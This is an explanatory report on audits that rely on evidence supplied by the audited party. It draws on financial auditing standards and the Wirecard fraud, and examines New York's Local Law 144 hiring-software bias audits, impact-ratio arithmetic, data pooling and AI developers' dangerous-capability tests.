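# Audit evidence supplied by the audited party: hiring-software bias audits and AI developers' safety tests

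## Who produces the evidence in an audit

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation, a system or a process against criteria set beforehand. Accountants audit company accounts, and a young industry now audits AI systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the usual purposes as checking compliance with a law, deciding on a certificate, testing a maker's claims, monitoring an organisation's own practices and finding weaknesses. Usually an auditor checks a claim for somebody who wants to rely on it but cannot check it personally.

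The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines audit evidence in its current standard, *AS 1105*, as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts the company's managers. Under *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the Financial Reporting Council's British text of the international standard, missing information can also be evidence, as when a manager refuses to sign a requested statement.

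Assurance is the degree of confidence an audit gives that a claim is true. Financial auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which is well short of certainty. They need enough good evidence to make it acceptably unlikely that they approve accounts containing a serious misstatement.

People also sort evaluations by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, the company tests its own product. A second-party evaluation is done by someone with a stake in the deal, typically a customer checking a supplier. A third-party evaluation is done by an organisation independent of the company, but definitions of "third-party" vary. Cen and Alur use the term only for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes paid firms, provided they are really independent.

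An audit's label, such as "third-party", identifies the examiner but not the source of the evidence. A third-party auditor can work entirely from files that the company wrote. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "direct assessment", in which the auditor runs the tests, from "indirect verification", in which the company runs them and the auditor judges the evidence it submits.

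### Five points of control

The audited party (the company whose product, model or conduct is under audit) can shape the evidence at five points without forging any documents.

1. **Whether an audit happens.** A company may conclude that no rule obliges it to hold one, or wait for a better moment.
2. **What it covers.** A narrow question can get an honest, clean answer while the trouble lies just outside it.
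3. **Which data or system version the auditor examines.** The sample may be unusually tidy, or the model may differ from the one customers use.
4. **How the test runs.** Settings, tools, time and effort all move the result.
5. **What gets published.** A company may release everything, a summary, or nothing.

Readers of a published audit can at least ask about the middle three, but outsiders can ask very little about an audit that never took place or a report that was never published.

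New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates. Before an employer first uses such a tool, and every year afterwards, an independent auditor must test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection or scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The employer must publish a summary.

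Vendors of hiring software also commission audits of their own products, choosing the auditor and negotiating what question the audit will address. Lam and colleagues use the term "collaborative audits" for work by an outside team without safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also observe that most audits of algorithms are never made public, often because the client's contract forbids it.

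The third case is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers run most of these tests on their own models and report the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model. Outside assessors sometimes take part, but Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside work that involves non-public information.

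| Who controls | New York bias audits | Vendor-commissioned audits | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an audit happens | The law, once the employer concludes that it applies | Vendor | Developer, under its own policy and in some places the law |
| What it covers | City rules | Vendor, by agreement with the auditor | Mostly the developer |
| Which data or version | Employer or vendor | Vendor | Developer |
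| How the test runs | Auditor, under city rules | Auditor and vendor | Mostly the developer |
| What gets published | Employer, with a summary as the minimum | Mostly the vendor | Mostly the developer |

### How accountants treat a company's own evidence

Financial auditors have long had to rely on evidence from the companies they audit, because most of what anyone can know about a company's accounts comes from its own records. Auditing standards allow auditors to use those records, but they grade evidence by its source and require more work where the source is weak.

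The auditing standards ISA 500 and AS 1105 grade evidence in nearly the same way. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company ranks above evidence from inside it. Internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over them. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and an original is more reliable than a copy. The Financial Reporting Council adds that these are generalisations with important exceptions, since an independent source may not know the answer. Collecting more evidence does not make up for its poor quality.

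An auditor who relies on information from the company must also test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. Completeness is harder to test. ISA 500 gives the example of debts to suppliers: an auditor can check the recorded debts to learn whether they are overstated, but to find debts the company left out, the auditor has to start from other evidence, such as later payments, unpaid invoices or the suppliers' own statements. Similarly, confirming every number in a file of AI test results will not reveal a test that the company omitted.

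The PCAOB found "significant and consistent rates of deficiencies" in how auditors test client information and evaluate evidence from third parties, as quoted in Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence*.

Managers' own assurances carry limited weight. A written representation is a letter in which management confirms something to the auditor, such as that it has handed over all the relevant records. The Financial Reporting Council classes it with internally generated evidence, which outside information can corroborate. Under AS 1105, answers from company staff alone are never enough to support a conclusion that a control works. The Financial Reporting Council also cautions that an expert employed by the company cannot ordinarily be considered more objective than its other employees. The same caution would apply to an AI developer's internal testing team.

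The strongest check on company-supplied evidence is confirmation, in which the auditor writes to an outsider, such as a bank, and the outsider replies in writing directly to the auditor. A reply that passes through the company's hands counts as company-supplied evidence. Under recently tightened American rules, auditors who receive an outsider's electronic documents through the company must evaluate their reliability for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB 2025). This includes learning where the documents came from and testing either the documents for alterations or the controls against alterations. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would also strengthen the international standard's requirements for judging reliability.

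### Wirecard: the missing letter to the bank

The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In countries where Wirecard had no licence, partner firms supposedly processed card payments for it, and large sums supposedly sat in escrow accounts (accounts that a trustee holds on another's behalf) at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The trustee was Citadelle, a local accounting company. Only the bank had both first-hand knowledge of the balances and no stake in them.

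In early 2016 EY asked the trustee, Citadelle, to confirm what Wirecard money it held. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that Citadelle's director replied in writing that it held none, although Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million there. EY now had the true answer from an outsider, but it asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter". Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, said the trustee had meant "direct cash" rather than "trustee cash", and promised a second confirmation. Citadelle produced one the same day.

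Both standards require an auditor who finds contradictory evidence to do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict. In this case, the audited party supplied the explanation.

Later confirmations would have counted as independent evidence in the ranking by source, but Wirecard, the audited party, had written them. In May 2016, according to court documents cited in The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026), the Wirecard executive Oliver Bellenhaus emailed Citadelle's director the wording for a letter confirming another €41.5 million. Bellenhaus later told judges in Munich that he then made fake bank statements and balance confirmations, which Citadelle sent to EY.

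A letter to OCBC could have exposed all this. EY did not send one between 2016 and 2018, according to people with first-hand knowledge quoted in *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* (The Irish Times). It relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws and argued that it legally had to rely on the trustee. Hansrudi Lenz, an accounting professor, told the same reporters that an auditor needs full control over the delivery of a confirmation.

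After press allegations, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows how far an investigator can get with evidence the audited party supplies. Nearly all the files were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate, and some arrived months late. Wirecard had told KPMG that no formal minutes existed of its 2016 and 2017 meetings with the partner firms, but EY supplied such minutes four days before the report's date. For about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts, KPMG saw the trustee's confirmations but no bank statements. Management never delivered the final representation letter that KPMG had requested. In the end, KPMG could not say whether the disputed revenues existed.

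Six days later, Wirecard stated in its own summary, *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), that the same revenues "have been verified", with the qualification "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". Von Erffa has since admitted forging documents but denied any part in the wider fraud, The Irish Times reported in *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). The forged documents concerned a €50 million payment whose authorisation KPMG had asked to see.

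EY finally uncovered the fraud when it asked Wirecard to move €440 million in four instalments, to prove with more than documents that the accounts were real. Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor* reports that the payments never came, and that senior managers at the trustees' banks then admitted that the certificates EY had seen were "spurious". In June 2020 Wirecard conceded that €1.9 billion did not exist, and collapsed.

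The Wirecard case is still in the courts. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that Citadelle's director was sentenced to ten years for 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion, and that a man who instigated five of them was sentenced to six and a half years. Both said they would appeal. In Munich, the verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is expected on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Germany's audit regulator found EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent, fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on listed companies as audit clients for two years. EY dropped its appeal but still disputed some findings, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024).

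### Error and fraud

EY argued in 2020 that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud". That is true of audits in general, but it is a weak defence of EY's Wirecard audits. Martin Wambach, the German parliament's special investigator, found that EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

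A misstatement is an error if it is unintended and fraud if it is deliberate. Much of an auditor's work is comparing records, such as the ledger with the invoice, or the company's figure with the customer's. A clerk who mistypes a balance does not also mistype the bank statement, so comparing the two reveals the error. A fraudster can guess which documents the auditor will compare and make them agree.

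Suppose, for illustration, that a balance is false and the auditor checks it against three documents. If the error is an honest mistake and each document independently has a one in ten chance of repeating it, all three will agree with the false figure one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If one person wrote all three to match the false figure, they will agree with it every time. Three matching documents are therefore strong evidence against an honest mistake but nearly worthless against a competent forger, and a fourth document from the same forger would add nothing.

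Auditing standards do not require auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries. Under AS 1105, auditors must investigate further when something suggests that a document may not be authentic. Citadelle's first reply in 2016 looks like such a sign. In AI, the tools for catching a determined deceiver are even less mature. Brundage and colleagues include the ability to catch one only in the highest of their proposed assurance levels, which they consider not yet feasible.

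Much can go wrong in an AI audit even when the company's figures are all true. The company may submit the dataset that makes it look best, or test a model half-heartedly for a danger it would rather not find. Accuracy checks won't catch either problem. Auditors are only likely to catch them by checking whether the evidence is complete or by designing tests themselves.

### The case for letting the company supply it

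Under AS 1105, the best evidence comes from a source that is both independent and knowledgeable, but few sources in AI are both. The developer knows which version of a model is running where, what went into its training, and which earlier tests went badly. An outsider who starts without this information will spend much of a limited budget gathering it.

Lam and colleagues go further and prefer indirect verification, which they assumed when drawing up audit criteria for New York's Local Law 144. It avoids duplicating work when a company already has an internal audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to the work to judge its rigour, so it helps to have different people run the tests and check them. The argument has some force, although Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI and have performed audits of this kind under the law. They acknowledge that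 direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

Confidentiality is another concern. Cen and Alur point to trade secrets and to the privacy and security risks of opening up datasets, and a hiring audit can involve thousands of applicants' records. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details of AI safety and security should not be made public. These concerns affect who may see the evidence, but they don't settle who should produce or check it. Companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with financial auditors and with the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

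## Who decides whether New York's hiring-audit law applies

Local Law 144 requires bias audits only from employers whose hiring software counts as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Each employer decides for itself whether its software qualifies. If it decides the software doesn't, it does not have to file, post or explain anything.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that produces a simple output such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A tool meets this definition only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

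Most of the argument is over "substantially assist". In April 2023 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, issued final rules giving the phrase a narrow meaning. The software falls within the law only if the employer does at least one of these things:

- relies on the output alone;
- weighs the output against other criteria and gives it more weight than any of them;
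- lets the output overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

An employer that gives a software score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% needs an audit. Weighting the two equally would remove that requirement without changing the software or any bias in it, because the score would no longer outweigh the interview. The employer would still need an audit if it let the score overrule its recruiters.

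The definition also requires that the computer at least partly work out which inputs matter and how much, so it excludes software that applies weights chosen by hand. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that such software is excluded even if somebody chose the weights in order to discriminate. A "candidate" is a person who has applied for a specific job, so software that searches for people to approach isn't covered. A tool that only picks applicants for interview does need an audit, even if humans make every final decision.

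If the tool qualifies, the employer or employment agency using it, not the vendor, must obtain the yearly audit. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be based in New York.

Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit summary on the jobs section of its website. The posting must include the audit's date, the source of the data, each group's impact ratio and the date the employer starts using the tool. The employer may instead post a clearly labelled link to the summary on another site. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool, and the employer may then lawfully remove it.

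Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that an AEDT will assess them and what it will assess. They can give this notice on their website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, if there is one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but the rules explicitly do not require employers to offer an alternative.

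The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. The law sets no minimum for the impact ratios, so an employer can post an audit with very low ratios and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### Lobbying and legal advice

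Groves and colleagues studied the 46 public comments from the last round of consultation on the rules, in January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves outside the law. Vendors and hiring platforms thought the law too broad and wanted to keep the test, which survived. (Groves and colleagues call the phrase a last-minute addition, but it was already in the law that the City Council passed in 2021. The narrow reading came later, with the rules. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments of their own.)

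They then interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. One said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and those who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. An auditor's work could include negotiating with lawyers over whether the law covered a client's tool. Interviewees from law firms advised clients on whether they complied with the law and how to do so. Another interviewee said the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources.

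These auditors would gain customers from a wider law, but employers' own statements support their account.

### 155 students look for audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were posting what the law requires. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked at 391 employers as a job-seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit report or a notice to candidates. The researchers then checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

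Researchers found 18 employers that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the share. On the other hand, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants individually. They also missed two audit reports that employers later supplied.

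The compliance rate can't be calculated from the 18 employers out of 391 that had posted an audit, because only the employers know how many of them were using an AEDT as the rules define it. The rate would be about 5% if all 391 were, 10% if 180 were, and 100% if only those 18 were.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. They give seven possible explanations for finding nothing. The employer may use no AEDT, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, which is lawful if the decision is right. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be deliberately withholding it, or may have posted its documents somewhere hard to find. Finally, it may notify applicants by email or post, which could explain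 a missing notice but not a missing audit summary, because the summary has to go online.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Employers with an easy answer were probably the most likely to reply, so this proportion is weak evidence about employers in general. One company wrote that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law changed the company's behavior without producing an audit.

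Some employers seem to have misread the test, or to have hedged. Several posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on such tools. That isn't enough to exempt them, because the law also applies when a tool's score carries the most weight. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT.

### Why the posted results look so good

The posted audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law under which regulators may look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but employers and their lawyers know it well.

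Nearly all the tools may really score above 0.8, and vendors have good reason to build them that way. But Wright and colleagues think it unlikely that almost no employer in their sample used a tool below that line, and the discretion the law gives employers could also explain the results. An employer that expects a poor result can lawfully avoid the audit requirement by giving the score less weight or by no longer using the tool in New York. An employer that has already paid for an audit and dislikes the result can leave it unposted. That is a violation if the employer still uses the tool, but outsiders can't tell it apart from an employer that has no tool.

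Wright and colleagues report, from Groves's team's interviews with auditors, that several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many AEDTs on the market, if not most, have ratios below 0.8. These are recollections, and nobody has counted the withheld audits. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and later removed it. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had since taken them down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

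A lawyer could well advise a client not to post its audit results, because a rejected applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for breaking the city's law at $547,500 a year and argue that a discrimination case can cost far more. In the federal settlement they cite, however, iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants, paid only $365,000. Their argument doesn't depend on a case costing more than the maximum fine, because the city is very unlikely to impose that fine.

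### The state audits the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of how the DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement ineffective.

State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies that the DCWP had, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, a consultancy that offers bias audits. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the companies as having published audits. The DCWP found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. According to DLA Piper, the city's staff had neither followed their own enforcement workbook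 nor consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

The 17 are potential violations that nobody has ruled on. Still, the gap between the two reviews is wide, given that anyone could read the documents online. All 32 companies had already posted an audit, so neither review could reveal anything about employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

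To find those employers, the DCWP relied mostly on complaints, and the complaint system barely worked. State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Staff did not log most of the calls as AEDT complaints. A department spokesperson had told Columbia News Service in 2024 that the city had received no complaints under the law. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, because rejected applicants usually don't know that software scored their applications or how much weight the score carried.

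Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that state auditors disagreed. The text of the law seems to support the auditors, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and does not require a complaint first.

The DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that, because its resources were limited, it relied mainly on complaints. This is weak reassurance, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance however much there was.

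The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, proper tracking of complaints, closer review of bias audits and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations, which could help it check an employer's account of how it uses a score. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found.

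### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the DCWP in January 2026. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

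The department's best-publicised cases have been about matters other than hiring audits. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, lists actions over hidden fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. In February DCWP (2026) announced compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, which Local Law 144 also covers, but that campaign was against illegal fees for job-seekers. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), which reviewed the city's enforcement in August, mentions no new case under the law and warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. Both reviews predate the autumn, and they could have missed a small settlement.

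More inspectors would help with missing and defective audits, but an employer could still avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives a score. Wright and colleagues therefore propose defining an automated employment decision tool by what it does, so that any system producing a simplified score or ranking from job-seekers' data would need an audit, however the employer claims to use it. They and Groves's team also propose that employers submit their audits to a central public repository.

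There is a case for the present rule. Regulators commonly leave companies to judge whether a rule applies to them, and Wright and colleagues accept that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on software. A wider definition would also cover scores that hardly affect anyone's chances. The city has so far kept the existing definition, including in its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how AEDTs affect employees.

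Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, uses a broader test. According to Cunningham and Witt, it will cover software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors weigh more. But it requires employers only to give notice that they use such a tool, not to have it audited for bias.

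## How the data and arithmetic of a hiring bias audit work

Once an employer accepts that Local Law 144 covers its software, it has to find an independent auditor and get the auditor a file of data. The file lists the people the tool assessed, the tool's result for each person and, where recorded, their sex and race. The auditor turns this into a table of ratios, using arithmetic simple enough for a spreadsheet. The harder questions are about the file, which comes from the employer or the vendor.

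### From applicants to ratios

The rules of the City of New York use one measure for tools that select or classify applicants and another for tools that score them. For a tool that selects, the auditor works out each group's selection rate:

selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selected ÷ everyone in the group who applied

For a tool that scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, which splits the applicants into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. Each group then gets a scoring rate:

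scoring rate = people in the group who scored above the median ÷ everyone in the group

Both kinds of rate lead to an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, a full table has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The audit includes combinations because a tool could advance women and Black applicants at acceptable rates overall while rejecting most Black women.

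The city's rules include sample tables, and one contains a mistake. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table by race and sex for the same tool, Hispanic men and women add up to 172 selected out of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. All the other rows agree. The mistake is harmless in an example, but anyone can check a real audit the same way, because employers must publish each group's number of applicants and rate as well as its ratio.

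Small groups produce unstable ratios. In the same sample, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let the auditor omit ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that group's size and rate and the auditor's reason for omitting the ratio, so a reader can calculate it.

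In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say the city should drop the 2% rule. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells bias-audit software. By their census figures, six of the 14 combined groups each make up less than 2% of New York's population: Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial men and women. They are right that the rule lets auditors skip some of the people the law is meant to protect. But even without the rule, a ratio based on a dozen applicants would still mostly reflect chance.

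### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, with its threshold of 0.8, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal agencies adopted these guidelines in 1978, and the city cites them as the model for its calculations.

The threshold is crude because it ignores sample size. In the city's example, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84 (170 of 390 selected, against 412 of 797 white applicants). That is above four-fifths, but by a standard test for comparing two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The ratio for Native American women, 0.79, is below four-fifths, but with only 17 people, the gap could easily be due to chance.

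The federal government is moving to rescind the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the main federal law against job discrimination. It objected to how they treat disparate impact, which is harm to one group from a practice that seems neutral. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House its proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027.

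Auditors in New York would keep computing impact ratios either way, because the formulas are in the city's own rules. The demographic categories are more likely to be affected, because the city takes them from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that form too. If the EEOC abolishes it, the city may have to write the categories into its own rules.

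### Scores and the median

A first draft of the city's rules compared groups' average scores, while the final version compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that neither measure reliably detects bias. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that performs these audits.

One objection to using the median as the cutoff is that employers seldom advance exactly the top half of applicants. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell-shaped curve with an average of 50 points, but the first group's scores are less spread out (a standard deviation of 6, against 14 for the second). Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people scoring above 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second get through, and the first group's ratio falls to 0.20.

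Filippi and colleagues also tried the measure on real data. A recruitment company gave them ten models' scores for 77,460 candidates and the cut-off it used, 50 out of 100. They checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of these, using the median instead of the real cut-off moved the ratio for at least one group across the 0.8 line. In three of those four, only the real cut-off gave a ratio below 0.8.

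The three misses aren't equally serious. In one, the ratio for Black candidates barely changed, from 0.80 at the median to 0.79 at the cut-off. In another, the low ratio for multiracial candidates didn't appear at the median, but the ratio for Black candidates there was 0.72, so a reader would have been warned about the tool anyway. The third was the only one in which every group looked fine at the median while one group, again multiracial candidates, fell to 0.78 at the cut-off. The real data therefore show a moderate problem, but the constructed examples show that it could be much worse, particularly for employers that advance only a few top scorers.

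Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives, averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. They accept that the auditor should test the employer's cut-off if it is fixed. If a vendor's customers each set their own cut-off, there is no single one to test, which is one argument for using a common cut-off like the median.

### The audits that employers published

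For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union. The city keeps no register, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites, where one audit often led to others. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. One report disappeared before the team could verify its figures, so they dropped it.

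By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered tools from 22 vendors. Eleven firms did the audits. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%.

Many of the audits lacked basic facts. The law requires the date the employer began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. In 62% they could not tell which jobs the tool was for, and in a few they could not identify the auditor. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones.

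In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A year earlier, Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios rather than audits and found only nine of 386 below 0.8. Much of the apparent conflict comes from this difference in what was counted. A full table has 23 ratios, three of which are always 1 because they belong to the groups with the highest rates. If each of the other 20 had an independent chance of nine in 386 of falling below 0.8, about 38% of tables would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

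The low ratios all came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest followed no clear pattern.

54% of the audits also reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. All but one of these were DCI audits of tools made by HireVue, a vendor of interview and assessment software, at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI combined its data in a way that sometimes made the benchmark a group other than the one with the highest rate. More than half of the 116 audits therefore came from one auditor's work on one vendor's tools for four employers, and these audits heavily influence any percentage "of audits" in this collection.

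### Whose records the auditor tests

Under the rules, audits should preferably use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use on applicants or employees. These records may come from the employer itself or from several employers that use the same tool, often pooled by the vendor. An employer may rely on pooled data only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The rules set no minimum share that the employer must contribute.

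DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, allows a good deal of freedom in choosing the data for an audit. Employers that pool their data need not have used the tool for the same kind of job. The law also doesn't restrict the period or region the records come from, though an audit that uses only some of the records should explain why. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino saw population breakdowns in published audits that made them doubt the data came from New York. They would require records from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. Without such limits, a company could send the auditor only the records from a year with good results and give a generic explanation for leaving out a bad year.

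Pooling can conceal one employer's problem even when every record is accurate. Here is an invented example with two employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 30 of 300 (10%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 0.90 |
| Pooled | 130 of 500 (26%) | 108 of 500 (21.6%) | 0.83 |

Employer A, whose ratio is far below four-fifths, can post the pooled 0.83. The pooled ratio is higher partly because it includes a better employer's data and partly because of where people applied. Employer A selects a far larger share of its applicants than employer B, and most of the women applied to A, which raises the women's pooled rate even though A treats them worse.

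Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose employer A selects half of its applicants and employer B a tenth, with no difference between men and women at either. If 400 men and 100 women apply to A, and 100 men and 400 women apply to B, the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although the ratio at each employer is 1.

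Pooling can help because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful result, and a first-time user has no records. A pooled ratio can also reveal a fault in the tool that no single employer has enough data to detect. But the employer posts the ratio on its own website, where a job-seeker will naturally take it to describe that employer. Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

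They also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying calculations. This may be lawful pooling of data, but someone comparing the four employers could mistake one set of results for four separate confirmations.

### Test data

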